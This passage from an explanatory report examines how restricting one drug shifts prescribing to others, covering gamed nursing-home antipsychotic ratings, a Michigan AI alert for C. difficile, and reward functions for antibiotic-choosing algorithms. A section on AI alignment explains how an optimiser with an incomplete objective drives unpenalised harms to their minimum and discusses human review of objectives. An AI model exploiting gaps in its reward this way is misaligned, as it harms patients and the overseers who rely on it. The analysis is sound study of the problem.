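The false diagnoses also harmed residents. Staff sometimes attributed the symptoms of an infection to schizophrenia before anyone had examined the resident properly, and people with dementia missed out on care that might have calmed them without drugs. A pharmacist must review each resident's drugs every month and query any antipsychotic given without good reason. A schizophrenia diagnosis looked like a good reason, so the false diagnoses also weakened this safeguard, which was separate from the ratings.

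CMS chose these homes for inspection and the inspector general then selected from the reports, so the 40 homes can't show how common the practice is. According to ASCP (2026), a society of pharmacists who work with nursing homes, the inspections date from 2018 to 2021 and CMS has since acted against false diagnoses.

### What CMS changed

CMS noticed the false diagnoses in 2016, a year after the rate began to affect star ratings, and piloted inspections to find them. In 2021 it used its targeted inspections only to audit schizophrenia diagnoses. Fortune (2023) reported further federal steps in January 2023, and a CMS letter posted by the Mississippi State Board of Medical Licensure cites a memo from that year on adjusting star ratings for erroneous schizophrenia coding. A home caught giving residents false diagnoses could now lose stars.

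CMS made a larger change in January 2026 when, as it had announced (CMS, 2025), it began calculating the rate from Medicare and Medicaid claims as well as the homes' own assessments. Leaving a drug off an assessment should no longer hide it if a claim shows the prescription. Claims also give CMS a second source for diagnoses, though a false diagnosis may appear there too if a doctor has billed for it.

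The new calculation has needed corrections. CMS found that it had wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia, and planned to correct the figures and the star-rating cut-points in April 2026, according to WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation*. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* (2026) reports that incomplete data also led CMS to include some hospice residents, about 2% of everyone counted in the first quarter of the year. New lists of drug and diagnosis codes take effect on 1 January 2027 (Skilled Nursing News' *‘Little Opportunity to Prepare’* (2026)).

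The ratings still don't penalise homes for using anticonvulsants. Inspectors can object to them, because under CMS guidance the use of other psychotropic drugs should not rise while a home cuts antipsychotics, unless residents have a clinical need for them. But CMS issued only about 3,000 citations a year for unnecessary psychotropic drugs in 2018 and 2019, roughly one for every five homes. An inspector also has to read a resident's records to find out why she takes gabapentin, since Medicare's drug claims don't give a diagnosis. In 2022, HHS OIG recommended adding diagnoses to the claims. CMS rejected the proposal, but agreed to examine whether homes were using psychotropic drugs as a whole appropriately.

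The reforms could even increase substitution. A home that can no longer use a false diagnosis to keep an antipsychotic out of its rating must stop the drug, replace it or accept a worse rating, and gabapentin still doesn't lower its star rating. A switch might still be an improvement for residents the home would otherwise have relabelled, because they would come off the antipsychotic and keep an accurate diagnosis.

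## An AI alert aimed at C. difficile in a Michigan hospital

Federal ratings gave nursing homes a reason to swap one sedating drug for another. In 2023 Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital, tried a gentler approach to preventing *C. difficile*. Every morning, software estimated each inpatient's risk of infection and flagged the patients with the highest scores. There was no financial or ratings penalty for ignoring an alert, and clinicians chose what to prescribe instead. Tang, Shepard and colleagues (2025) report in *Guiding Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts in a Hospital Setting With AI* that doctors used less of three antibiotics, but the infection rate barely changed.

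### How the software scored patients

The software uses logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, describe an earlier version. It turned each day of a patient's stay into a long list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether she was taking a particular drug or whether a laboratory result was in the top fifth. Each fact had a weight. The model added up the weights of the facts that were true, and converted the total *z* into a risk between 0 and 1:

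risk = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The weights could change during a stay, so a drug might count for more on the tenth day than on the third. The model learned them from admissions between 2013 and 2017, and the only outcome it used was whether each patient tested positive for *C. difficile* before leaving. Resistance and infections that began at home therefore had no effect on the score. In the study of order sets, infections that began at home outnumbered those that began in hospital.

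The deployed version achieved an area under the curve of 0.822 on patients admitted in 2021, meaning that a patient who later developed the infection had a higher score than one who didn't about 82% of the time. The earlier version achieved 0.767 in a live test on 26,864 hospital stays, slightly below its 0.778 on stored records from the previous year. Ötles and colleagues traced most of the drop to differences between live and stored data, not to changes in patients or care.

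Even a good ranking flags many patients who will never develop the infection. *New AI tool supports best practices to prevent spread* (Clark, 2025) reports that Tang ran simulations to choose the alert threshold. The team chose the 91st percentile of past scores. They expected this to catch 31% of infections and flagged patients to be five times as likely as average to develop one. The hospital recorded roughly one infection for every 300 stays, so about one flagged patient in 60 would have become infected. The true share was probably higher, because the team directed most alerts to ten units with many cases. If a replacement drug has drawbacks, dozens of patients may face them for each infection that a switch could prevent.

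### What staff did with the alerts

When a doctor in one of the ten units opened a flagged patient's record, two alerts appeared. One asked for an order to put a sign on the door, telling everyone to wash their hands with soap and water before entering. The other listed ways to reduce the patient's risk:

- stop unnecessary antibiotics
- stop unnecessary acid suppressants, which reduce stomach acid and which the team treated as another risk factor
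- ask specialists to check any reported allergy to β-lactams
- recommend yogurt, if suitable

Pharmacists throughout the hospital saw a high-risk flag in the list they already used for medication reviews. On weekdays, four doctors from the study team also reviewed the records of the highest-risk patients and sent specific advice to the doctors treating them.

The handwashing measure failed. *Targeting Clostridioides difficile Infection Prevention Efforts with Artificial Intelligence*, a conference abstract by Tang, Clark and colleagues (2025), reports that 2,151 of 12,983 stays in the ten units were flagged. Doctors ordered the sign for 76.6% of the flagged stays, but nurses didn't always put it up, and few staff followed it. Of 17 prescribers interviewed, 6 tended to ignore the alerts and 10 couldn't recall their content. A prescriber received only one or two of these alerts a week, but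 already had to respond to six to eight others a day.

Clinicians ordered an allergy consultation in 5.4% of flagged stays. Michigan Engineering's *Clinically deployed AI guidance for preventing C. difficile spread* (2025) explains that these consultations can widen the choice of replacement drugs, because many patients with a recorded penicillin allergy are no longer allergic. It is hard to tell whether 5.4% is low without knowing how many flagged patients had a recorded allergy.

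All seven pharmacists whom the team interviewed had contacted a patient's doctors because of the flag, and six said the new routine wasn't disruptive. Tang and colleagues think the routine worked because the flag fitted into reviews that pharmacists already did. For the doctor, each call was a small penalty for continuing the drug.

### Too few infections to show an effect

The study compared 39,046 hospital stays in the year to August 2022 with 40,515 stays in 2023, leaving out the four months when the hospital introduced the alerts. Infections rose from 127 to 148, and the crude rate rose from 4.98 to 5.65 per 10,000 patient-days.

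Matching the earlier stays to those of 2023 raised the earlier rate to 5.76, which turned the increase between the two periods into a slight decrease. The patients did differ between the periods. COVID-19 accounted for 6.4% of the earlier stays and 2.4% of the later ones, and the share of patients with a recent hospital stay grew from 26.1% to 33.7%. But the adjustment moved the earlier rate by seven times the final difference of 0.11, so a small flaw in the matching could hide a real benefit or produce a false one.

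Allowing only for chance, the true effect could be anything from a 25% fall in the infection rate to a 20% rise. If the alerts had reached 31% of the patients who would become infected and prevented 30% of those infections, the overall rate would have dropped by about 9%, or 13 infections a year. Before the study, the team calculated that it had a 95% chance of detecting a reduction if its measures were at least 30% effective. That looks optimistic for a hospital with fewer than 200 cases a year.

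The change in antibiotics would probably have prevented even fewer infections. The main Israeli estimate implied that replacing all piperacillin-tazobactam at a hospital like Sheba would cut infections by about 15%. If the same were true at Michigan Medicine, its 16% cut in the drug would be expected to reduce infections by 2% to 3%, or about four a year. The flat infection rate is therefore almost no evidence on whether the change in prescribing helped.

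### Which antibiotics fell and which rose

The table gives days of therapy per 1,000 days present in hospital, adjusted for differences between patients. Ampicillin-sulbactam is another penicillin combined with a drug that protects it from bacterial enzymes.

| Drug or group | Before | After | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piperacillin-tazobactam | 59.21 | 49.58 | −9.64 (−12.93 to −6.28) |
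| Ampicillin-sulbactam | 20.45 | 17.63 | −2.82 (−4.59 to −1.03) |
| Clindamycin | 3.38 | 2.34 | −1.04 (−1.60 to −0.47) |
| Ceftriaxone | 19.20 | 18.01 | −1.19 (−3.28 to 1.03) |
| Cefepime with metronidazole | 9.00 | 10.98 | +1.98 (0.52 to 3.43) |
| Fluoroquinolones | 26.44 | 28.32 | +1.88 (−0.90 to 4.43) |
| Carbapenems | 16.05 | 16.90 | +0.85 (−1.43 to 3.13) |

Use of the first three drugs fell by 13.5 days in total, and use of the last three drugs or groups rose by 4.7. If the whole rise was substitution, it replaced about 35% of the lost days. Cefepime plus metronidazole would account for 15%, fluoroquinolones for 14% and carbapenems for 6%. These shares are rough, since chance could explain the rises in fluoroquinolones and carbapenems.

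The rise in cefepime with metronidazole is harder to dismiss. Its interval excludes zero, but Tang and colleagues class it as not significant because they corrected for the number of outcomes they tested (*P* = 0.24). The correction reduces the risk of mistaking chance for a real effect, but it also makes a real rise in a replacement easier to miss, which is the more serious mistake here. Doctors in Virginia turned to the same combination when piperacillin-tazobactam ran out, so a real shift in Michigan is plausible. If the table counts a day on both drugs as one day, the rise would be nearly four days by the usual measure, which counts it as two.

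The other 65% of the lost days may not have been replaced, or drugs missing from the table may have replaced them. The most important omission is cefepime without metronidazole, an obvious alternative for patients who don't need a drug against anaerobic bacteria. Vancomycin and the narrower penicillins are missing too. The team analysed hospital-wide trends because changes in individual patients' prescriptions were difficult to extract from its data.

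The article's main text doesn't give a figure for total antibiotic use, which would narrow this down. Michigan Engineering and Clark both report "10% to 15% fewer days on antimicrobials", with no increase in length of stay, readmissions or deaths. If that reduction refers to all antibiotics, it doesn't fit the table. Use of the seven listed drugs and groups fell from 154 days to 144, or 6.5%. A 10% cut would have been 15 days even if the hospital had used no other antibiotics. The reported reduction may cover only certain drugs or only the flagged patients.

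Total antibiotic use can rise while use of the targeted drugs falls. *Impact of a syndrome-based stewardship intervention on antipseudomonal beta-lactam use* describes a community hospital that tried to reduce its use of β-lactams active against *Pseudomonas*, such as piperacillin-tazobactam. Over 12 months, use of these drugs fell from 52 to 47 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days, but use of other β-lactams rose from 49 to 57 and total antibiotic use rose from 355 to 376.

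It is also uncertain how much of the fall in Michigan the alerts caused. Piperacillin-tazobactam use fell by 16.8% among flagged patients and did not change significantly among the others, which suggests that the alerts had an effect. But use across the whole hospital fell by almost as much, 16.3%. If flagged patients had received half of the drug before the alerts, for example, use among the other patients must also have fallen by about 16%, unless the mix of patients changed. For the drop to have been confined to flagged patients, they must have received nearly all of the drug. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that other stewardship work was happening at the same time.

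The main text doesn't report resistance or treatment failure either. Stable death rates would make large harm to patients less likely, but they wouldn't show whether more infections needed a second drug or whether carbapenem-resistant bacteria had become more common. So we can't tell from the reported results whether the alerts reduced harm or moved it. I think they more likely reduced harm modestly than shifted it and did net damage, because the listed replacements made up for only about a third of the lost days. Counting the missing drugs could change that.

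### Flagging a harm and choosing a drug

Software that helps doctors prescribe can assess the patient or recommend a treatment. *Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing* (Hatton, Quarton and colleagues, 2025) includes both in its definition, but the two carry different risks of substitution. The Michigan score is an assessment of the patient and doesn't rank the available drugs, so a doctor who stops piperacillin-tazobactam still has to decide what will treat the infection, whether the patient's kidneys can tolerate it, and whether to save a carbapenem for someone else.

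A physician assistant in Michigan kept some lung-transplant patients on acid suppressants despite their high *C. difficile* scores. Such patients often have acid reflux, which raises the risk that the body will reject the new lung. The score did not account for rejection, so a program that minimised only the risk of *C. difficile* would have stopped the drugs.

In the main Israeli estimates, carbapenems carried a lower risk of *C. difficile* than piperacillin-tazobactam. A program that chose between them on that risk alone would pick meropenem, a carbapenem, even if this increased antibiotic resistance. Carbapenem use in Michigan rose only slightly, if at all, probably because clinicians had other reasons to avoid those drugs. If an algorithm selects the drug, its objective should include those reasons, or a doctor should be willing to overrule it.

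A hospital couldn't safely use the score to choose an antibiotic by entering each option and picking the one with the lowest predicted risk. The model's weights partly reflect which patients used to receive each drug, a problem that may also have distorted the Israeli and HCA estimates. The model can still rank patients well by risk, because ranking doesn't require knowing how a different prescription would change a patient's risk.

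Leaving the choice to clinicians limits both the damage and the benefit of an incomplete score, because the prescribers who ignored the alerts couldn't be led by them to a worse drug or a better one. A pharmacist who calls about *C. difficile* draws attention to one harm, so a busy doctor may accept the suggested alternative without thinking much about other harms. One resident said the calls were a useful prompt to narrow antibiotics but sometimes a nuisance, and didn't always make a change.

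Evidence on software that advises on the first antibiotic is somewhat better. Hatton and colleagues reviewed 15 studies, including four randomised trials, and found high-quality evidence that the software reduces broad-spectrum prescribing. The chosen drugs covered the bacterium responsible about as often as before (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.97 to 1.63), which is some reassurance that the narrower drugs still worked. A similar check would have improved the Michigan study.

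When assigning patients, some intensive care nurses used the score to avoid giving the same nurse both a patient with *C. difficile* and a patient at high risk of it. This moves some exposure to lower-risk patients, because the nurse caring for the infected patient usually has another patient too. It prevents infections if those lower-risk patients are less likely to fall ill after the same exposure. But the score also depends on how close a patient is to infected people, so a low score may partly mean that the patient hasn't been exposed yet. Tang and colleagues learned of the practice from conversations with staff and had no way to measure its effect.

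## Reward functions for algorithms that choose antibiotics

The Michigan software ranked patients by risk and left the choice of drug to clinicians. A program that chooses the drug itself needs a formula for scoring the options, called a reward function. For antibiotics, the formula has to balance the benefit to the patient against whichever harms its designers chose to penalise.

### Algorithms for bladder infections

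Two studies from Boston applied such trade-offs to real patients' records. In *A decision algorithm to promote outpatient antimicrobial stewardship* (2020), Kanjilal, Oberst and colleagues trained models to predict which antibiotics would work against a woman's urinary infection. American guidelines recommend nitrofurantoin or trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole first and fluoroquinolones second. Doctors still prescribe fluoroquinolones in more than 40% of uncomplicated cases, according to CIDRAP's *Researchers create algorithm to improve antibiotic UTI treatment*, probably because they fear resistance to the first-line drugs.

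The algorithm recommended the narrowest-spectrum drug that its models predicted would work. In a test on 3,629 patients from 2014 to 2016, it reduced the use of second-line drugs by 67% (HealthDay, 2020). It was also 18% less likely than the doctors to choose a drug to which the bacteria were resistant (Medical Xpress, 2020).

Several of the same researchers turned the trade-off into an explicit formula. Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, used 15,806 samples from women at two Boston hospitals. The laboratory had tested every sample against nitrofurantoin, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin, so the team could check what would have happened with any of the four. The reward for a drug was

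*ω* × (1 if the bacteria are susceptible) + (1 − *ω*) × (1 if the drug is first-line)

where *ω* is a weight between 0 and 1, and each bracket counts as 0 if its condition is false. The program picks a fluoroquinolone only if its chance of working exceeds the best first-line drug's by more than (1 − *ω*)/*ω*. At *ω* = 0.88, one of the team's settings, that margin is about 14 percentage points.

The first three rows of the table come from the study's test on 3,941 samples. The last row follows from its resistance rates.

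| Policy | Bacteria resistant to the chosen drug | Second-line use |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Algorithm, mild penalty | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Algorithm, strong penalty | 10.7% | 0.9% |
| Nitrofurantoin for everyone | 11.0% | 0% |

With the strong penalty, the program did only slightly better than a rule that ignores the patient. Most of its advantage over the doctors came from avoiding fluoroquinolones and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, to which 19.6% of the samples were resistant. Prediction mattered more under the mild penalty. Giving ciprofloxacin to a random 30.4% of the women and nitrofurantoin to the rest would have failed in about 9.6% of cases, compared with the program's 8.9%.

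Boominathan and colleagues also tried an earlier method based only on whether the drug would work. It almost always recommended fluoroquinolones, which are second-line drugs, because fewer bacteria resisted them. So the program's second-line use ranged from close to 100% with no penalty to close to zero with a strong one.

The penalty applies to a class of drugs and has no term for *C. difficile* infection, but this omission would probably do no harm here. Ciprofloxacin nearly quadrupled the odds of *C. difficile* infection in the 2026 study of older outpatients, and VentureBeat also lists aortic tears among the risks of fluoroquinolones. Nitrofurantoin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are probably safer in both respects, so moving women to them should also reduce harms that the formula leaves out.

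A more serious omission is that the formula doesn't penalise the two first-line drugs for the resistance their use may promote. The doctors had prescribed them to about two-thirds of the women, and the strong penalty raised that to 99%. The stored samples can't show how the extra use would affect resistance, because they reflect the old prescribing.

Boominathan and colleagues scored their policies on only the two outcomes in the table. Nobody in either study took a drug because an algorithm had recommended it, so the results don't show whether following the recommendations would have helped more women recover. Kanjilal described plans in Medical Xpress for randomised trials to find out. The women in the explicit-formula study had an average age of 34 and uncomplicated infections, so the results may not apply to the feverish 78-year-old woman.

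Later work by the same group offers some reassurance about the replacement drugs. In *Reassessing the management of uncomplicated urinary tract infection*, Jones, Shih and colleagues used machine learning to look for patient differences that could bias a comparison of treatments. According to ContagionLive's *Machine Learning Validates Guidelines for Treating UTI* (2025), this analysis and one based on factors chosen by specialists both supported the 2011 guidelines, although resistance had changed since then.

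### A simulator in which resistance responds to prescribing

A newer line of work simulates the resistance that a policy creates. Lee and Blumberg (2026), in *abx_amr_simulator*, describe a package for training programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. At each step of the simulation:

1. The simulator generates one or more patients. Each has a probability of bacterial infection, a chance of recovering without treatment, and values for how much a successful or failed treatment matters.
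2. The agent sees estimates of some of these facts and the latest figures on resistance. For each patient it chooses one antibiotic or none.
3. Each course adds pressure to an imaginary leaky balloon for that drug, and the pressure slowly escapes when use falls. The pressure determines the probability that a new infection resists the drug. Users can also make one drug add to the resistance to another.
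4. The simulator calculates the reward, and the next patients arrive.

(The balloons have nothing to do with Burke's, though the last option in step 3 would let a user simulate something like his.)

The reward has two parts:

overall reward = (1 − *λ*) × individual reward + *λ* × community reward

The individual part of the reward counts successful treatments, failures and side effects. The community part penalises resistance to every antibiotic in the simulation, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two parts. The community part uses observed levels of resistance, which may be out of date or wrong, so it penalises a drug too little when surveillance underestimates resistance to it.

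Neither the software paper nor its companion describes a term for *C. difficile*. A user could enter colitis as a side effect of each drug, but it would affect only the patient who took the drug. Raising *λ* would also reduce the weight given to colitis, because the formula multiplies the whole individual part of the reward by 1 − *λ*.

### What the agents learned without a penalty on resistance

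The first published experiments, in Lee and Blumberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship* (2026), all used *λ* = 0, but the agents still learned to limit resistance.

The baseline for the agents was a fixed rule that gave each patient the drug with the highest expected benefit to that patient, or nothing if no drug was worth giving. Agents that chose drugs directly did poorly once there were two to choose from. The successful agents were "hierarchical", meaning they learned when to apply each of 9 or 15 hand-written prescribing rules. The table compares their median total reward with the fixed rule's when they had accurate information. "Mixed patients" means half had a high risk of infection and half a low one.

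| Drugs available | Fixed rule, identical patients | Agent, identical patients | Fixed rule, mixed patients | Agent, mixed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −218.5 | −209.4 | −269.8 | −179.3 |
| Two | −123.8 | −95.5 | −129.4 | +14.8 |
| Two, with shared resistance | −154.4 | −126.4 | −175.7 | −32.9 |

With a mix of patients, the agents gained mainly by withholding antibiotics from people at low risk. When ten patients arrived at each step and the information was poor, the fixed rule drove resistance towards 100%, while the agents kept it low and cured more patients.

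The agents could do this without a penalty because they treated every patient. Their reward added up the results for all patients in a run, so a course that made a later patient's infection untreatable reduced the agent's own total. The reward therefore already counted resistance as a harm at *λ* = 0. A doctor who writes one in every 200 of a town's prescriptions sees only about one in 200 of the later failures her prescriptions cause, because the rest occur in other doctors' patients.

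Lee and Blumberg plan a version with several agents in different places and patients who move between them. Each agent's prescribing would then add to resistance in the other places, as happens between hospitals, and a positive *λ* would have a larger effect. But adding agents would not add a penalty for *C. difficile*, because no course of antibiotics in the simulation makes another patient ill with it.

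### Raising *λ* in the three-drug example

Suppose an agent chooses among the small model's three invented drugs or gives no drug. The individual reward is the drug's benefit, and the community penalty is its resistance harm. The table shows the scores as *λ* rises. External harm includes the *C. difficile* harm, which the agent doesn't count. Giving no drug has no benefit or harm.

| *λ* | A | B | Drug C | No drug | Choice | External harm |
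|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 8.5 | 0 | A | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6.75 | 6.5 | 6.13 | 0 | A | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3.75 | 0 | B | 6 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.38 | 0 | B | 6 |
| 0.95 | −2.35 | −0.5 | −0.53 | 0 | No drug | 0 |

The agent switches from drug A to drug B when *λ* passes one third, and treats nobody when *λ* is above 0.9. As in the small model, it never chooses drug C. If the community part also included *C. difficile* harm, the agent would switch directly from drug A to drug C at a *λ* of about 0.43.

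This is an inference from the formula and invented numbers. Lee and Blumberg have published no such result, and the simulator might give different results. An agent that treats every future patient already has a reason to avoid A, so it could move to B without an increase in *λ*. It might also split courses between B and drug C. In the two-drug experiments, the agents switched rapidly between drugs, which let resistance to each one fall while they used the other. If a higher *λ* mostly led the agent to treat fewer low-risk patients, *C. difficile* would fall along with resistance.

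A test would need three antibiotics, A, B and C, and a simulated reservoir of *C. difficile*. Resistance would build up quickly to A and slowly to B and C. A would be slightly better for the patient than B, and B better than C. Each course of B would add five times as much to the reservoir as a course of A or C, and the reservoir would infect later patients. Users can replace the package's components with their own, so the test would require new code but not a new simulator.

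The experimenter would train agents at values of *λ* from 0 to 0.9, first with *C. difficile* infections recorded but left out of the reward, then with them included in the community part of the reward. The published experiments used 20 trained copies of each agent and ran each copy three times, which would be enough here too. The results should include the number of courses of each drug, the number of patients left untreated, resistance and *C. difficile* infections.

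If the inference is right, resistance should fall while *C. difficile* rises over some range of *λ* in the first set of runs. That rise should disappear in the second set, and also in the first set if drug C becomes slightly better for the patient than B. If the agents instead cut both harms by withholding treatment, the danger is smaller than the three-drug table implies.

### Incomplete contracts and reward functions

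Leaving something out of a reward function isn't always a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare reward functions with contracts, which almost never say what should happen in every situation. People writing contracts fail to foresee some events, find it too expensive to write terms for others, and leave out what no court could verify. Sometimes they leave gaps because they expect to renegotiate once they know more.

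Most of these reasons apply to prescribing. Resistance is hard to verify because nobody can trace a resistant infection to one prescription. Lee and Blumberg left bacterial species out of their simulator to keep the agent's decisions easy to interpret, which also leaves less to specify. *C. difficile* may be missing for a similar reason.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also take from Holmstrom and Milgrom the lesson that a weaker reward for the measurable task can be better when another task goes unmeasured. In the three-drug example, any *λ* below a third does better than any above that. Another solution from the economics of contracts is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of running it. For a program, this would mean a reward based on the overall result. The reward for the simulated agents with *λ* = 0 came close to this for resistance, but it did not account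 for *C. difficile*.

People can work under incomplete contracts because other rules fill the gaps. Suppose a contract pays a worker to carry boxes across a room but doesn't cover a vase in the way. The worker walks round the vase because she knows she would be blamed or billed for breaking it. A robot whose reward function has the same terms as the contract knocks the vase over. Similarly, a doctor under a restriction on fluoroquinolones is guided by unwritten rules, such as a reluctance to use meropenem for a mild infection. These rules don't always work, as when doctors in Virginia apparently ordered cefepime to avoid a telephone call.

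One way to preserve doctors' unwritten rules is to let the program hand cases back to the doctor. Boominathan and colleagues added a "defer" option, which earned the reward for whatever drug the doctor had chosen plus a small bonus. As the bonus rose, the program kept fewer cases and chose the ones in which doctors had done worst. In the cases it kept, it reduced ineffective choices by 2.0 percentage points when it deferred in 45% of all cases and by 3.1 points when it deferred in 85%.

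The program scored the doctors' decisions with the same incomplete formula. Suppose a doctor prescribed ciprofloxacin because a woman was allergic to one first-line drug and had failed on the other. If the formula leaves out those facts, it scores the prescription as a mistake, and the program is more likely to decide the case itself than defer to the doctor. Deferral therefore preserves the doctor's choice mainly where the program would have made the same one. A hospital that wanted doctors to judge the harms missing from the formula would need to select the deferred cases some other way, for instance by sending every patient with poor kidney function back to the doctor.

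A general-purpose language model that recommends antibiotics may follow some of the rules that a reward function leaves out, because its training text includes a lot about saving carbapenems and avoiding *C. difficile*. But it has no penalty weight *λ* that a hospital can inspect or adjust. The hospital could estimate how much weight the model gives each harm by changing one fact at a time in an invented case. If the advice stays the same when the case mentions a *C. difficile* outbreak on the ward, the model probably gives that harm little weight. This test doesn't show how the weights might change with a new version of the model or a differently worded question.

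### When an optimiser drives unmentioned attributes to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about incomplete objectives. They describe the world by attributes, each with a minimum and scored so that more is better. In a hospital these might be patients cured, bacteria that antibiotics still kill, and freedom from *C. difficile*. The attributes share limited resources, so more of one leaves less room for the rest. People value all the attributes, but the program's objective includes only some.

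According to the theorem, if the program's changes converge to a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum there.

To prove this, suppose the program has settled but an unmentioned attribute, say freedom from *C. difficile*, is still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would free some resources, which the program could use to increase an attribute that its objective does mention, raising its score. A program that optimises completely would therefore not have settled there.

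This argument needs several assumptions:

- Attributes vary continuously, so small exchanges are always possible.
- Every attribute uses the shared resource, so a cut in any unmentioned attribute makes room for more of a mentioned one.
- The objective always rises with the attributes it mentions, and nobody changes it.
- The program eventually gets as close as possible to the highest score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute at its minimum may still be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which an incomplete objective is sure to end badly. Loosely, any change to the world must become impossible or undesirable if taken far enough, and the minimum of an attribute the objective omits must be low enough. Diminishing returns are one common reason the first condition holds. In their example of a program that recommends content online, people's overall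 utility rises at first and then falls, so early results can be misleading.

The Boston method that optimised only for effectiveness fits the first theorem quite well. Its objective left out restraint in using fluoroquinolones, and that restraint fell almost to zero. In the three-drug example, an exact maximiser that penalises only resistance also chooses the drug with the greatest *C. difficile* harm.

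But the second result depends on the numbers. If drug C had a benefit of 9.5 instead of 8.5, the same maximiser would choose it, and the unpenalised harm would be as low as any of the drugs allows. A formulary, the list of drugs that a hospital stocks, also doesn't allow every possible trade-off. Nobody can adjust drug C to be slightly better for the patient in exchange for slightly more *C. difficile*. The program can only pick from the list, and the drug that scores best on the penalised harms may be good or bad on the others.

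Penalising one harm may also reduce harms that carry no penalty. A clinic that adopted the Boston penalty on fluoroquinolones would probably reduce *C. difficile* too, and the British campaign against *C. difficile* seems to have reduced resistance. A program that withholds needless antibiotics reduces both harms, even if its objective penalises only one.

A short list also limits the loss. In the example, prescribing B instead of drug C loses 3.5 units of net value per course, and further optimisation cannot increase this loss. The limit applies only to a single course with a fixed amount of harm, and the harm per course can grow as resistance and spores accumulate.

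The protection also weakens as the program is given more to decide. Seven drugs, alone or in pairs, give 28 options. If the program also picks one of ten durations, there are 280, and some of them will slightly improve the outcomes the reward function counts while greatly increasing a harm it leaves out. A hospital is therefore safer from this problem if it lets the software choose only the drug, and not combinations or durations.

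Real programs may not fully optimise their reward. In Lee and Blumberg's experiments, agents did better when the simulator exaggerated the difference between high-risk and low-risk patients than when it showed the difference accurately. A perfect optimiser could not gain from a distortion that added no information, so these agents had room to improve. If the reward leaves out some harms, agents that optimise it better could cause more of those harms.

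### Holding a harm constant, or updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first requires the program to keep every attribute that the reward function omits at its starting level. In the three-drug example, this forbids any switch from A that increases *C. difficile* harm, which rules out B. With resistance penalised in full, the program then chooses C, which scores 7.5, over A, which scores 7.

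The hospital would only have to know which drugs are worse than A for *C. difficile*, not how bad a case of colitis is relative to a resistant infection. Comparing the drugs may still be difficult, because estimates for piperacillin-tazobactam disagree widely. The rule also protects only against listed harms.

In the second remedy, people review the results at regular intervals and change the objective. At each review they choose the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, and the program optimises those until the next review. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility rises if two conditions hold. The program must lower an attribute outside the objective only when this helps one in it, and it must change the world slowly enough between reviews. Without the first condition, the only policy sure to avoid a loss of utility is to switch the program off at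 once.

The proof also assumes that people can see every attribute at each review, including those the program ignores. If a hospital could measure *C. difficile* harm that well, it could usually add it to the objective. Updating the objective is more useful when a harm was left out because nobody expected it, or because its size was unclear until prescribing changed.

Michigan Medicine recorded 148 *C. difficile* infections in 2023, or about 12 a month. If a new algorithm raised that rate by a fifth, a hospital of that size would need about 17 months of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, even if it knew its old rate exactly. A rise in antibiotic resistance could take much longer to detect.

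The hospital could slow the program down by using it on only a few wards. But those wards would have fewer infections to count, so each review would take longer to produce an answer.

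## Covering the replacements: total-use targets, weighted indices and monitoring

Infections are slow to count, but a hospital pharmacy can see within a month or so which drugs doctors are using in place of a restricted one. The hospital can then include the replacements in its scheme, for instance by limiting total antibiotic use or giving every drug a weight. The benefit depends on how much replacement there was, which has varied widely among hospitals that cut a drug sharply.

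### Four hospitals that cut a drug

Soroka, a 1,100-bed hospital in southern Israel, halved its use of quinolones without an obvious rise in its use of other antibiotics. *Impact of an Antibiotic Stewardship Program* (Ziv-On, Friger and colleagues, 2021) compared the two years before the hospital's stewardship programme with the four years after. Total antibiotic use fell from 76 to about 52 defined daily doses per 100 patient-days. Quinolones fell from 10.4 to 4.9, amoxicillin-clavulanate from 18.7 to 7.8 and aminoglycosides from 2.2 to 1.5. Use of all other antibiotics also fell, from 44.7 to 37.8, or about 15%.

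Use of one drug could still have risen within that remainder. Doctors at Soroka needed authorisation for most antibiotics, but not for ceftriaxone or older cephalosporins such as cefuroxime. In urine samples, the share of *E. coli* resistant to ciprofloxacin fell from 33.6% to 30.1%, while the share resistant to cefuroxime rose from 26.3% to 32.8%. A shift in prescribing to cephalosporins would explain the rise, but so would ESBL-producing bacteria spreading through the region for other reasons.

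Ziv-On and colleagues conclude that a programme can reduce resistance whichever drugs it targets, as long as overall use falls. Their results support this for quinolones and gentamicin. Resistance to amoxicillin-clavulanate rose slightly, although doctors more than halved their use of it. The median age of the patients with *E. coli* dropped from 70 to 63, and younger people have usually taken fewer antibiotics, so the change in patients may explain some of the improvement.

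Crouse Hospital in Syracuse, New York, cut piperacillin-tazobactam use much more, and other antibiotics replaced most of what it cut. In 2022, 77% of the hospital's *Pseudomonas* isolates were susceptible to the drug, compared with 95% the year before. From April 2023, the hospital's order forms listed cefepime, with metronidazole if needed, as the first choice. A pharmacist checked every piperacillin-tazobactam order on weekdays and suggested cefepime, or ceftriaxone for patients at low risk of *Pseudomonas*. The table gives days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days from Geneva, Medugbon and colleagues (2026), *An evaluation of piperacillin-tazobactam antimicrobial stewardship intervention*.

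| Drug | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piperacillin-tazobactam | 134.3 | 12.0 | 22.8 |
| Cefepime | 32.0 | 85.2 | 58.8 |
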